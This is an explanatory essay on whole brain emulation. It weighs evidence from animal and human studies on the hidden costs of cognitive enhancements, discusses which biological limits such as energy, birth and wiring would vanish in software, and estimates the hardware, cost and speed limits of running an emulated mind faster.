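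That leaves 41 of Lee's mutants with no reported drawback. For most of them, this is very weak evidence that no drawback exists. The object test on the GABA mice used 11 normal animals and 13 altered ones, which is typical of the field. Suppose a change makes mice worse at something by half a standard deviation, equivalent to about 7 or 8 points on an IQ scale. With groups of that size, even a test for exactly that deficit would give a statistically significant result only about one time in five.

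Testing for everything has the opposite problem. If a change has no side effects at all and the experimenter runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A single cost reported from a long list of tests needs to be confirmed in a second batch of animals, as the pain result was. Lee wants laboratories to agree on a standard set of tests covering movement, pain, anxiety, social behaviour and flexibility.

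When researchers deleted Dicer1, a gene that cells need to make small regulatory molecules, in adult mice, the animals' memory improved. For up to 14 weeks afterwards, the researchers found no dying neurons and no change in movement, anxiety or daily rhythm. This is a decent result, but 14 weeks is a small part of a mouse's life and an even smaller part of the time someone might want to run an emulation.

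### Flies, wasps and guppies bred for better brains

A biologist can also breed the best learners in each generation, rather than alter one gene, and see what else changes in their descendants. This comes closer to testing why natural selection had not already favored the best learners.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, at the University of Fribourg, let fruit flies choose between pineapple and orange, one of which they had laced with bitter quinine. They then bred from the flies that remembered which fruit to avoid. Within about twenty generations the flies learned much better, as Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026) recounts, but their larvae competed less well for food than ordinary larvae. In 2008 James Burger, Kawecki and colleagues reported that flies bred for learning also had lifespans about 15% shorter. They also found that flies bred for long life were almost 40% worse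 at learning when young, though the difference disappeared with age.

The second experiment is more persuasive. Weak larvae alone could result from intense breeding for any trait. *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete* lists other experiments in which flies became worse competitors after being bred for fast development or for resistance to germs and parasites. A link between learning and lifespan that appears from both directions is harder to dismiss, although nobody has established the mechanism.

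Using memory has drawbacks, as does having it. Flies that have just formed a long-term memory die sooner without food and water than flies that have not. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) note in *What are the costs of learning?* that hungry flies may stop forming such memories altogether. An emulation cannot starve, so forming memories would instead use up electricity and computing time.

Liefting's own experiment found hardly any downside to faster learning. Her team bred parasitic wasps to learn more quickly to associate a colour with food. On a scale where 0 means no memory and 100 means that every wasp chooses correctly, the average rose from 23 to 34 in ten generations. The fast learners had no significant disadvantage in fat reserves, number of eggs or later memory, and their brains were no bigger. If fast learning had seriously harmed the wasps, they should have lost it once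 the team stopped selecting for it, but they lost only a little over 22 generations.

The effect on lifespan is less clear. At any given age, the fast learners died at an estimated 1.22 times the rate of the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.69. That range is compatible with no increase in the death rate, but also with an increase of as much as 69%. So even with 160 wasps in each group, the wasp results don't contradict the fly results.

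Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size, with three lines in each direction. Measuring the brain requires killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first, then used the parents' brain sizes to choose which young to keep. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports a 9% difference in brain size after two generations. By the fifth generation, the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

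Large-brained female fish did better on a task that tested telling different numbers of objects apart. The large-brained fish, especially males, had smaller guts, and they produced fewer offspring. One would expect this if brain and gut compete for the same energy.

The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed that the number task showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended that interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Later tests had mixed results. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found in *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014) that large-brained males learned a maze faster. In another test, brain size made no difference to how well females coped when the experimenters repeatedly swapped which choice earned food.

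Larger brains did not make every other trait worse. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that large-brained males had more developed sexual traits, whereas a simple shortage of energy would predict less developed ones. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females survived better among predators, but large-brained males did not. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found that the genes for bigger brains went with a more "proactive" personality. This might be good or bad for guppies, but people would want to know about such a change before having their own brains enlarged.

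The design compares large brains with small ones, so it can't show how much a fish loses by going from an ordinary brain to a large one, which is the change that matters for enhancement.

Cleverness can also harm an animal by changing how it behaves. Psychologists at the University of Exeter tested pheasant chicks, released them, and reported in *The quick are the dead* that birds that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer. The researchers' best guess, according to Nautilus, is that slow birds stuck to one reliable feeder while flexible ones wandered and met more predators. If so, the same brain would do better or worse depending on its environment, and an emulation's environment is very different from a pheasant's.

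### People with unusual abilities

The human evidence is weaker than the animal evidence. Researchers cannot breed people for memory or give them extra receptors, so they rely on rare families, volunteers and surveys.

In 2007 Sanjay Sisodiya and colleagues tested a family with an inherited disease that slowly destroys photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells of the retina. Affected members carry a mutation in RIMS1, a gene for a protein that helps synapses release their transmitter, and they scored unusually well on mental tests, including tests of verbal ability. Photoreceptors depend on the same protein, so a change that speeds up transmission in the cortex could plausibly also destroy photoreceptors. In 2022 another team put the equivalent mutation into flies and found that it increased transmitter release.

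But this is one family, whose members share many other genes and an upbringing. Sisodiya's team found no link between common RIMS1 variants and verbal IQ in a larger group of people, and no RIMS1 mutations among that group's top scorers. People who are losing their sight may also come to rely more on verbal memory. If the mutation does work as the team suspected, the loss of sight is a bodily side effect that an emulation would avoid if it received its images from a camera.

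Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh (2013) found a trade-off between learning new material and using it automatically. For six days, their volunteers learned made-up symbols for numbers while a weak electric current passed through the scalp. Current over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, helped people learn the symbols but made the new knowledge less automatic. The researchers measured automaticity by checking whether a symbol's value interfered when people only had to judge its printed size. Current over the prefrontal cortex slowed learning but made that knowledge more automatic.

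The result is neat, but it comes from only about 20 people in three groups. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions of this kind of stimulation in healthy people and found no reliable effect on cognition. Others objected to how they had combined the studies, and this experiment used six days of training rather than a single session. Even so, any doubt about the gain also applies to the cost, because both were measured in the same small experiment.

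Some people can say what they did on almost any date since childhood. Scientists described the first such person in 2006. She called her memory exhausting and said she could not control it. Aurora LePort and colleagues (2012) studied eleven people with this ability and found that they did about as well as anyone else on most standard memory tests, but had more obsessive tendencies. Lawrence Patihis and colleagues (2013) showed that they form false memories as easily as other people. The obsessiveness may be a side effect of the ability, or it may be the cause, if they remember their days so well because they keep going over them.

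Klotho, a protein linked to long life, is the most promising human case with no known cost. About one person in five carries a single copy of the gene variant KL-VS, and Dena Dubal and colleagues (2014) found that carriers did better on average across several mental tests, in three groups totalling more than 700 people. Mice engineered to make more klotho also learned better. In a 2023 study, a single low dose of the protein improved memory in old monkeys, but higher doses did not.

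Later studies of KL-VS have had mixed results, and in some earlier ones people with *two* copies died younger. As with the sickle-cell gene, the variant may harm only people who inherit it from both parents. That could explain why not everyone has it, and one copy would be harmless. The mouse results are more concerning, because extra klotho increased the amount of NR2B at the synapses and blocking NR2B abolished the gain in learning. Researchers should therefore test these mice for pain.

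### Counting the costs

The table leaves out stimulant drugs, which belong with the proposals to tune dopamine, and genes that enlarge the cortex, which belong with the proposals to add neurons. "Unknown" means nobody has shown a cost, whether or not anyone has looked hard for one.

| Boost | Cost found | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra NR2B (mice) | More pain after inflammation | Cognitive |
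| Extra AC1 (mice) | Slower to unlearn fear | Cognitive |
| Calcineurin inhibited (mice) | Slower to unlearn fear and aversions | Cognitive |
| No FKBP12 (mice) | Poor relearning, repetitive behaviour | Cognitive |
| No GCN2 (mice) | Worse memory for a frightening place | Cognitive |
| Extra EC-SOD (mice) | Worse memory for a frightening place | Cognitive |
| Altered GABA receptor (mice) | Overexcitable brain, abnormal behaviour | Cognitive |
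| Dicer1 deleted in adults (mice) | None in 14 weeks | Unknown |
| The other 40 mutants in Lee's review (mice) | None reported there | Unknown |
| Bred for learning (flies) | Shorter life, weaker larvae | Bodily |
| Bred for learning (wasps) | None significant | Unknown |
| Bred for brain size (guppies) | Smaller gut, fewer offspring | Bodily |
| RIMS1 mutation (one family) | Loss of sight | Bodily |
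| Brain stimulation (people) | Loss of a related skill | Cognitive |
| Exceptional autobiographical memory (people) | Obsessive tendencies | Cognitive |
| One copy of KL-VS (people) | None known | Unknown |

Of the twelve boosts with a reported drawback, nine have a cognitive one and three a bodily one. A mind without a body would avoid the three bodily drawbacks. These counts don't give the odds that a drawback is bodily, because different kinds of laboratory reported the two kinds. The mouse researchers study memory and pain, so they tested those. Their animals had food and no predators, so a mutant that needed a tenth more food would have looked healthy. Evolutionary biologists bred the flies and guppies, and they routinely count eggs and measure lifespan.

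The mouse mutants are still the best guide to what would happen if an engineer changed one setting in an emulation, because their makers did nearly the same thing. When researchers noticed a drawback in these mice, it was usually in unlearning, relearning or excitability. Moving to software removes none of these problems, so an engineer would be wise to test for them first.

An emulation might gain most from the 43 boosts whose drawbacks are unknown. If Algernon's law holds for the larger ones, they have hidden drawbacks, but any bodily ones, such as a bigger appetite or smaller litters, would hardly matter to an emulation. For nearly all of the 43, nobody has done the experiment that would show what kind of drawback there is, if any. It would measure what the animal eats, how long it lives and how many young it raises, and include a full set of mental tests.

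## Which biological limits disappear in software

An emulation would escape the bodily drawbacks found in the clever flies and the big-brained guppies. But the physical limits on brains work through different mechanisms, and some of them still have an effect when the brain becomes a program.

### Energy

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. Much of that energy goes on pumping ions. When a signal crosses a synapse, sodium flows into the receiving cell, which must then use energy to pump it out again. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, put currents at excitatory synapses at 57% of the energy used in electrical signalling and spikes at 23%. The need to save energy may explain why neurons in the cortex seldom fire and why their synapses often release no neurotransmitter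 when a spike reaches them.

To study how the cortex responds to food shortage, Padamsey's team underfed adult male mice for two to three weeks, until they weighed 15% less. The mice ate their fill before each recording so that hunger itself would not affect the results. Neurons in the visual cortex spent 29% less energy on excitatory currents and fired as often as before, but they became less precise. These neurons respond best to lines at a particular angle, and in the underfed mice the range of angles they responded to was 32% wider. The mice could still distinguish striped patterns that differed by 10 degrees, but they did worse than well-fed mice when the difference was 7.5 degrees.

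Ten days of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored the precision in food-restricted mice. This suggests that the neurons were saving energy in response to a signal, not simply running out of fuel. If the human cortex reacts as the male mouse's does, a brain scanned after a long final illness, when many people lose weight, might keep saving energy as an emulation, despite a plentiful supply of electricity, until someone corrected the signal.

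The effect may depend on sex. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, found that energy use in the visual cortex fell by 12% in underfed females and 24% in males, and that selectivity for angle fell by 13% and 27%. Neither change in the females was statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed a real effect about half the size of that in males. Both experiments also compare too little food with enough, so they don't show that a well-fed cortex would become more precise than normal if its energy were unlimited, which is what someone enhancing an emulation would hope for.

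Flies provide a clearer example of a trade-off that software removes. Padamsey and colleagues cite studies in which experimenters switched long-term memory back on in starving flies, and the flies remembered again but died sooner.

### Birth and childhood

Bostrom and Sandberg count the birth canal among the limits that held back the human brain. In 1960, the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued that walking upright favoured a compact pelvis while large-brained babies needed a roomy one, and that humans resolved this conflict by giving birth while the brain was still immature. A newborn human's brain is 28% the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates, according to *Take it to the limit*.

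Anthropologists now dispute most of this. One group of critics measured people walking and running and found no link between hip width and energy use. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (Grunstra, Betti and colleagues, 2023) replies that a reanalysis of the same data shows a weak link, and that the volunteers were young recreational runners, whose hips were unlikely to include the worst shapes for running. The paper also argues that a wide canal has a different disadvantage, because it makes the pelvic floor muscles more likely to fail. Neanderthal fossils fit this second explanation. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion from the Palomas and Dederiyeh* (Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues, 2026) reports that the parts of the pelvis that matter for birth were very similar in Neanderthal and modern women, while the parts that matter for walking differed, though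 the study had only two adult female Neanderthals to examine.

Another hypothesis, which doesn't involve the pelvis, is that birth comes when the mother's energy use nears the most her body can sustain. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* objects that mothers reach that limit while breastfeeding, not while pregnant.

Some primates have a tighter fit at birth than humans. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026) remeasured the birth canal in a wide range of primates. The human fit is the tightest among living apes, but in squirrel monkeys the baby's head can be larger than the canal. In one captive colony of these monkeys, 16% of infants were stillborn. A very bad fit can evidently persist in some species, so the canal limits head size less strictly than it seems to.

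An emulation is never born, so it escapes this limit whichever side is right. The dispute still affects what we should expect from a larger brain. The birth canal restricts a newborn's head, but most human brain growth happens after birth, so our ancestors could in principle have had larger adult brains by extending that growth. If they did not, something besides the canal was stopping them, possibly a cognitive drawback that an emulation would share.

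Growing for longer took more food and put children at risk for longer. A newborn's brain accounts for about 60% of its metabolism, and a long childhood was far more dangerous for hunter-gatherers than it is now. Even today, Sotala notes, people need two or three decades before they can do productive work, and raising a child in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. Copying an adult emulation avoids all of this. But childhood is also when a brain learns, and *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* describes the idea that growing after birth lets the surroundings shape the circuits. New tissue added to an emulation would not need food, but it would still need to learn.

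### Wiring, delay and heat

Distant parts of the cortex communicate through long fibres, which make up the white matter. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared mammals of very different sizes in 2000 and found that the volume of white matter $V_w$ grows faster than the volume of grey matter $V_g$, where the cell bodies are:

$$V_w \propto V_g^{1.23}$$

Doubling the grey matter therefore takes about 2.3 times as much white matter, and an ever larger share of the skull goes on cables.

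Faster nerve fibres also take up more space. In a fibre with an insulating sheath, signal speed is roughly proportional to diameter, while volume depends on the diameter squared, so doubling the speed over the same length requires four times the volume. In a bare fibre, speed rises only with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed requires sixteen times the volume. At 5 metres per second, a signal takes 20 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain. Signals have further to travel in a larger brain, and only thicker fibres can keep the delay down, which makes the brain larger still.

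An emulation stores each connection as an entry in a table and its delay as a number, so the size of a skull doesn't limit either one. Computer chips have their own wires and delays, which count as part of the hardware cost.

Nearly all the energy a brain uses ends up as heat. For someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, a fifth of the total comes to about 20 watts. Blood carries most of this away, at around 12.5 millilitres per second, and each millilitre absorbs about 3.8 joules per degree, so it leaves the brain warmer than it came by roughly

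$$\frac{20}{12.5 \times 3.8} \approx 0.4\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

A brain that used twice the power with the same blood flow would warm its blood by about 0.8 °C. This would significantly change how fast ion channels open, but more blood flow would prevent it. Heat was probably a milder limit than fuel. In an emulation, temperature is a constant that the engineer sets in the ion channel equations, and the heat of the chips doesn't change it.

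### Settings adjusted to one another

If evolution kept a setting in the brain low to save energy or space, removing that limit in software may well change the setting's best value. But the best value also depends on the brain's other settings, which evolved alongside the old value, so raising the setting won't necessarily help.

For example, the underfed mice's synapses delivered 29% less current, but their neurons still fired at the normal rate because other changes made up for it. The cell membranes had 22% more resistance, so a given current changed the voltage more, and the resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike. Inhibition also weakened in proportion to excitation.

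Suppose an engineer emulates one of these brains, notices that energy is now free, and turns the excitatory synapses back up to full strength without touching anything else. If voltage rises in proportion to current, each input will push the cell towards its threshold by

$$\frac{1}{0.71} \approx 1.4$$

times as much as in a well-fed mouse, while inhibition is still weak. The edit restores a perfectly normal value and might produce a brain prone to seizures.

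Making unreliable synapses reliable poses the same problem. If a synapse releases transmitter on only one spike in four, making it release on every spike quadruples its average input to the next cell, while that cell's threshold and the inhibition around it are still suited to the original amount.

Removing delays could reverse what a brain learns. In laboratory preparations, a synapse strengthens if the signal arrives just before the receiving cell fires, and weakens if it arrives just after. If the receiving cell fires 10 milliseconds after the sending cell, but the signal takes 20 milliseconds to reach the synapse, it arrives too late and the synapse weakens. With no delay, the same two spikes would strengthen the synapse.

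The change is still possible, because an engineer can adjust several settings together. A living brain makes such adjustments itself, at least within its normal range. When Padamsey's team let underfed mice eat freely for several days, the mice's neurons became precise again. An emulation with accurate update rules should also readjust after an edit, which might fix problems caused by a poorly designed edit but might also undo a useful one within a week.

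### Limits that remain

Some limits come from the job the brain has to do and would apply to any learning network with a fixed number of connections, whatever it was made of.

One biological limit is interference between memories. A network stores many memories in the same synapses, so each new one disturbs the others. In John Hopfield's standard 1982 model, a network of 1,000 neurons can hold about 140 random patterns. Beyond that, it loses old and new patterns alike. Learning in sequence causes interference well before a network is full. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that added one, then on sums that added two, and it forgot the first set as it learned the second. People forget much less in such cases. A leading explanation is that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new events quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns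 slowly. If so, making the cortex learn faster would weaken this protection against forgetting.

The closely related tradeoff between stability and flexibility is easiest to see in a toy model. Let each new memory reset a random fraction $q$ of the synapses. After $t$ further memories, the part of the network that still carries the first one is

$$q(1-q)^t$$

A flexible network with $q$ at 10% starts with a trace ten times as strong as a stable network with $q$ at 1%. After about 24 more memories the two traces are equally strong, and after 50 the stable network's is more than ten times as strong. In 2005 Stefano Fusi and colleagues showed that synapses with both fast and slow states reduce this tradeoff between initial strength and durability. Real synapses may work somewhat like that, but the tradeoff remains.

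A brain also has to work out which connections contributed to a good outcome. If an outcome is the sum of equal, independent contributions from $N$ synapses, its correlation with any one of them is only $1/\sqrt{N}$, and it takes on the order of $N$ trials to tell whether that synapse helped. Brains presumably use better information than a single success-or-failure signal, but nobody knows quite how they do it. Software can avoid this problem, because the method that trains artificial networks calculates every connection's share of an error. But installing that method would replace the brain's own learning rules, and the program would lose much of what made it an emulation.

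Experience is also scarce. Someone who lives to 80 and sleeps eight hours a night is awake for about 1.7 billion seconds. With 100 trillion synapses, that is one waking second for every 60,000 synapses. Genes and the regularities of the world must therefore determine much of how synapses are set, and adding synapses without adding experience leaves less evidence for setting each one.

### Trials on copies

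Brains are much easier to modify and test in software than through evolution. An engineer can make exact edits, change many settings together, return to a saved state, and run trials on many copies.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, begins with a use of saved states that doesn't require altering the brain. Human performance varies widely with fatigue and boredom. An operator could save an emulation regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for every short job. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The evolutionary optimality challenge is easy to answer here because animals cannot return their brains to an earlier state. However, each copy's life ends with its task, and anything it learned is lost unless someone saves the copy again.

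For actual alterations, copies make unusually good experimental subjects because they start out identical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual threshold, an experimenter needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

subjects in each group. Detecting half a standard deviation takes 64, several times what the mouse laboratories typically used. Detecting a twentieth takes 6,400, which is hopeless with mice and conceivable with software. Shulman warns that some changes may work only for the individual tested, however, and thousands of copies of one person are still one person.

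When settings interact, the number of combinations quickly exceeds the number of copies available to test them. Twenty settings that can each go up, go down or stay put have about 3.5 billion combinations. A million copies could repeatedly test each change alone and every pair of changes, but only a tiny fraction of the other combinations, so engineers would need some theory of which settings to change together.

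Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and he regards the ability to delete the failures as essential. If emulations have experiences, as many people who take the idea seriously suppose, this would mean making many people ill and then ending their lives. That is a reason to do the early work on partial models and animals, even if human copies would give better data.

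Short trials have a further weakness that more copies cannot cure. Imagine that 10,000 altered copies each run for a month and none breaks down. Together they have lived for 833 years, and if the risk is the same every month, the experimenter can be 95% confident that it is below about

$$\frac{3}{833} \approx 0.4\%$$

a year. But a fault that takes two years to develop will not have appeared in any of them. Interference builds up as memories accumulate, and update rules act over years, so slow faults are exactly what one should expect from tampering with learning. A month might not reveal that an emulation was losing its childhood, or gradually ceasing to care about its family. Tests of a lone copy would also miss whatever shows only in long dealings with other people.

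Saved states also help least with faults that take a long time to appear. Restoring last month's copy erases a month of memories. If the harm takes ten years to notice, restoring a safe copy erases ten years, and the person who lived them may not agree to it. To find a fault that takes two years to appear, an experiment has to run a copy for two years of its own time, though this takes less calendar time if the emulation runs fast enough. Competition could also shorten the trials, since Shulman expects rivals to be under pressure to adopt alterations that raise output even at some risk of insanity or changed values.

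## Running an emulated brain faster

Running an emulated brain on a faster computer speeds up every process in it by the same factor. This avoids the mismatch that can arise when one setting is changed and the others are not. Of all the proposed enhancements, uniform speedup is therefore the least exposed to the argument that evolution has already tuned the brain.

### The same brain on a faster clock

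A simple equation for a neuron shows why:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -V + I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the cell's voltage above its resting level, $I(t)$ is the input it receives at time $t$, and the time constant $\tau$ sets how slowly the voltage responds. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the cell fires and $V$ drops back to zero.

Suppose that $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 15 millivolts, and a steady input would eventually raise $V$ to 20 millivolts. The cell fires after

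$$\tau \ln\frac{20}{20-15} \approx 28 \text{ ms}$$

With $\tau$ cut to 4 milliseconds, it fires after 5.5 milliseconds, exactly a fifth of the time. The same holds when the input varies. If $U(t) = V(kt)$ is the original voltage played back $k$ times as fast, then

$$\frac{\tau}{k}\frac{dU}{dt} = -U + I(kt)$$

A neuron with its time constant divided by $k$, receiving its input $k$ times as fast, goes through the same voltages in the same order. Most of its input is spikes from other neurons, which arrive $k$ times as fast if the transmission delays are also divided by $k$. The update rules have to speed up too, including the slow ones that stabilise a memory over hours.

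Speeding up the emulation wouldn't require editing any of these numbers. A simulator advances the brain in small steps, often of 0.1 milliseconds, and the result of a step doesn't depend on how long the computer takes to compute it. If the computer finishes each 0.1-millisecond step in 0.02 milliseconds, the emulation runs at five times natural speed. An emulated person with no contact with the outside world could not tell how fast the emulation was running.

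Biologists have come close to testing this in a living brain. In 2008 Michael Long and Michale Fee cooled HVC, a region that controls song in zebra finches. The birds sang up to 45% more slowly, from the shortest sounds to the longest sequences, but the sounds otherwise hardly changed. The experiment covered only one region and one behaviour, but it shows that a real circuit can run at a different speed and produce much the same output.

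The evolutionary optimality challenge is also easy to answer for speed, since no mutation could have sped up every chemical process in the brain by the same factor. Running an emulation faster requires more powerful hardware.

### A fast mind in a slow world

The outside world does not speed up with the brain. At five times natural speed, a reply that takes one second takes five subjective seconds. A film played at normal speed appears in slow motion, and a voice with a pitch of 200 hertz is heard at 40 hertz. Software could store the sound and play it back faster, but it could not supply words that the speaker has yet to say, so the wait for words affects live conversation but not books or recordings.

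Controlling a robot body would be harder. A cup dropped from one metre lands after 0.45 seconds, or 2.3 subjective seconds, so gravity would seem 25 times weaker. The emulation would have to relearn how to walk and catch. A virtual body in a virtual room avoids this, because the computer can run both at the same speed as the brain.

### Cutting delays alone

An engineer who wanted quicker reactions might remove the transmission delays but leave the neurons unchanged. This speedup is not uniform, and it can change the order in which spikes arrive.

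Suppose neuron A fires at 0 milliseconds and its spike takes 12 milliseconds to reach neuron C. Neuron B fires at 5 milliseconds and its spike takes 3 milliseconds to reach C. B's spike arrives first, at 8 milliseconds, and A's arrives at 12. Without the delays, A's spike arrives first, at 0, and B's arrives at 5.

If C fires at 10 milliseconds in both cases, the spike-timing rule described earlier strengthens B's synapse and weakens A's in the original brain, but strengthens both in the altered one. The two brains would therefore learn different things from the same experience. Some circuits also use delays to calculate. Barn owls locate sounds by comparing their arrival times at the two ears, using the delays produced by nerve fibres of different lengths.

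Removing delays would also make an emulation harder to run quickly. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* that computers sharing a simulation can go as long as the shortest transmission delay between exchanges of spikes, because no spike can affect another neuron sooner. If the shortest delay is 1 millisecond, each computer can work through ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds between exchanges. With no delays, the computers would have to exchange spikes at every step.

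### Chips, memory and price

A 2026 online forum post estimates that running one human emulation at natural speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022 for AI work. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. These figures need checking because the post's author used Claude, an AI model, extensively for the calculations and the writing, and credits it with the appendix that contains the detailed arithmetic.

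Memory determines how many chips the emulation needs. It has to store the strength of each synapse, which neurons the synapse connects, and any other data used by the learning rules. The author estimates the total at 1 to 3.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 3.5 petabytes would fill about 44,000 of them. The lower figures depend on deleting the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested this in a detailed model of a whole brain, and it might change the person.

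The estimate also depends on efficient software. Cortical neurons fire only a few times a second, so if a simulator updated every synapse 10,000 times a second, more than 99.9% of the updates would be unnecessary. The author assumes that the software leaves each synapse alone until a spike arrives, then calculates all the changes since the last spike. Without this saving, the emulation would need 400,000 to a million chips.

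Zanichelli and colleagues agree that memory and the connections between chips, not processing power, are the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. Their agreement is not fully independent support, because the forum author took the neuron model and the number of calculations it needs from their data.

Actual simulations have been much slower than the forum estimate. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the Fudan network needed 14,012 chips and still ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how often its neurons fired. A Japanese model of the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower. For the forum estimate to hold, about 20,000 newer chips would have to run more complicated neurons, with many more synapses, at least 65 times as fast as the Fudan team managed. Better chips and software could provide some of that speedup, but nobody has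 demonstrated it.

In the newest run at human scale, from September 2026, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It saved memory by recalculating synapses from a rule whenever the program used them. This works for a network generated from brain scans and random numbers, but it would not work for an emulation of a particular person, because no short rule can regenerate synapses shaped by a lifetime of experience.

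### The ceiling on speed

The forum author thinks an emulation could run at up to about five times natural speed. The calculation assumes that all the chips must finish one step of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time before any starts the next. At $N$ times natural speed, each step can therefore take at most $100/N$ microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes about 11 microseconds. The remaining time must cover the synapses and the messages between chips.

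| Speed | Time per step | Time left after updating neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 µs | 89 µs |
| 5× | 20 µs | 9 µs |
| 10× | 10 µs | None |
| 100× | 1 µs | None |

The 11-microsecond estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every chip reaches its theoretical top speed. At half that speed, the updates would take 22 microseconds and the emulation could not reach five times natural speed. At a tenth of top speed, it would run slower than a real brain. Feng and colleagues report 24.44 quadrillion calculations a second, about 1% of the theoretical maximum for the nodes they used. But updating neurons is more regular than delivering spikes, so it should come closer to the maximum than the program as a whole.

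The assumption that chips must synchronise at every step is too pessimistic. In the model that Feng and colleagues ran, the shortest delay was one step, but the average was about 76. An engineer could try to keep neurons with short delays between them on the same chip, so that only spikes with longer delays would have to travel between chips.

Adding chips would leave each one with fewer neurons to update, but it can slow the simulation down. Schöfmann and colleagues simulated a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses, at a record 22.7 times natural speed on four chips. On eight chips it ran at no more than 15.6 times natural speed, because a model this small gains more from keeping its neurons close together than from extra processing power.

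These chips are fast partly because their memory sits next to their processors, but each chip has little memory. With the same number of synapses per chip, emulating a brain with 100 trillion synapses would need about 1.3 million chips. Delivering one spike across one synapse took 13 billionths of a joule. If each synapse in a human brain carried one spike a second, the emulation would use 1.3 megawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts.

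Running an emulation faster makes each hour of thought cheaper, up to the maximum speed, because the synapses take up the same memory at any speed. If 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, an hour of thought costs $40,000 at natural speed and $8,000 at five times that speed. The forum author estimates that a senior professional costs about $200 an hour.

### Thousandfold speedups

Earlier writers expected much greater speeds. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes typical emulations running about a thousand times faster than people, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers factors of ten thousand and a million. These numbers seem plausible if one compares a neuron, which fires at most a few hundred times a second, with a transistor, which can switch billions of times a second, but a chip in the forum estimate has to simulate 4.3 million neurons at every step.

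Distance also limits an emulation's speed. At a thousand times natural speed, a 1-millisecond delay in the brain lasts one microsecond. Feng and colleagues report that a single hop across LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds, so a spike with a 1-millisecond delay in the brain would arrive late.

No law of physics rules out a thousandfold speedup, but it would require memory and processors packed much more tightly than in today's data centres. A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online discussion, thinks even ordinary uploads would need new, more brain-like hardware with a three-dimensional structure, and doubts that anyone will mass-produce it by 2040.

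### How much sooner the work gets done

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from adding processors, also applies to speeding up a mind that depends on slow equipment. Running the mind faster shortens the time it spends thinking but not the time it spends waiting for the equipment.

Suppose a chemist's project requires nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for reactions. At five times natural speed, the thinking takes 1.8 months and the whole project takes 2.8 months instead of ten. At a thousand times natural speed, the thinking takes under seven hours, but the project still takes a month because the reactions are no faster.

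| Share of the project that is thinking | Gain at 5× | Gain at 100× | Gain at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 50 | 91 |

A mathematician might be close to the bottom row, while a biologist who has to wait for mice to grow old would be above the top one. The same limit applies to what Sotala calls a "speed explosion", in which emulated researchers design faster computers, run on them, and design the next generation even sooner. He notes that the time needed to build the computers could stop this. If design and construction each take a year, even infinitely fast designers would need a year per generation.

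### Speed and the quality of thought

A faster emulation has more thoughts in a day, but they are the same thoughts it would have had at natural speed with more time. Its working memory is no larger, and it has the same blind spots. When there is a deadline, extra time can still improve the result. If someone has a 10% chance of solving a problem in any given hour, five independent hours raise the chance to

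$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

If the problem is beyond that person, the chance stays at zero.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a proposal to run emulated researchers faster so that they can work out how to make advanced AI safe. One commenter thinks an ordinary research community could probably solve the problem in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Another expects the researchers to settle on something that merely sounds plausible. Neither offers much evidence. A hundred years would help less if the emulations had fixed synapses, since they could not build on what they discovered.

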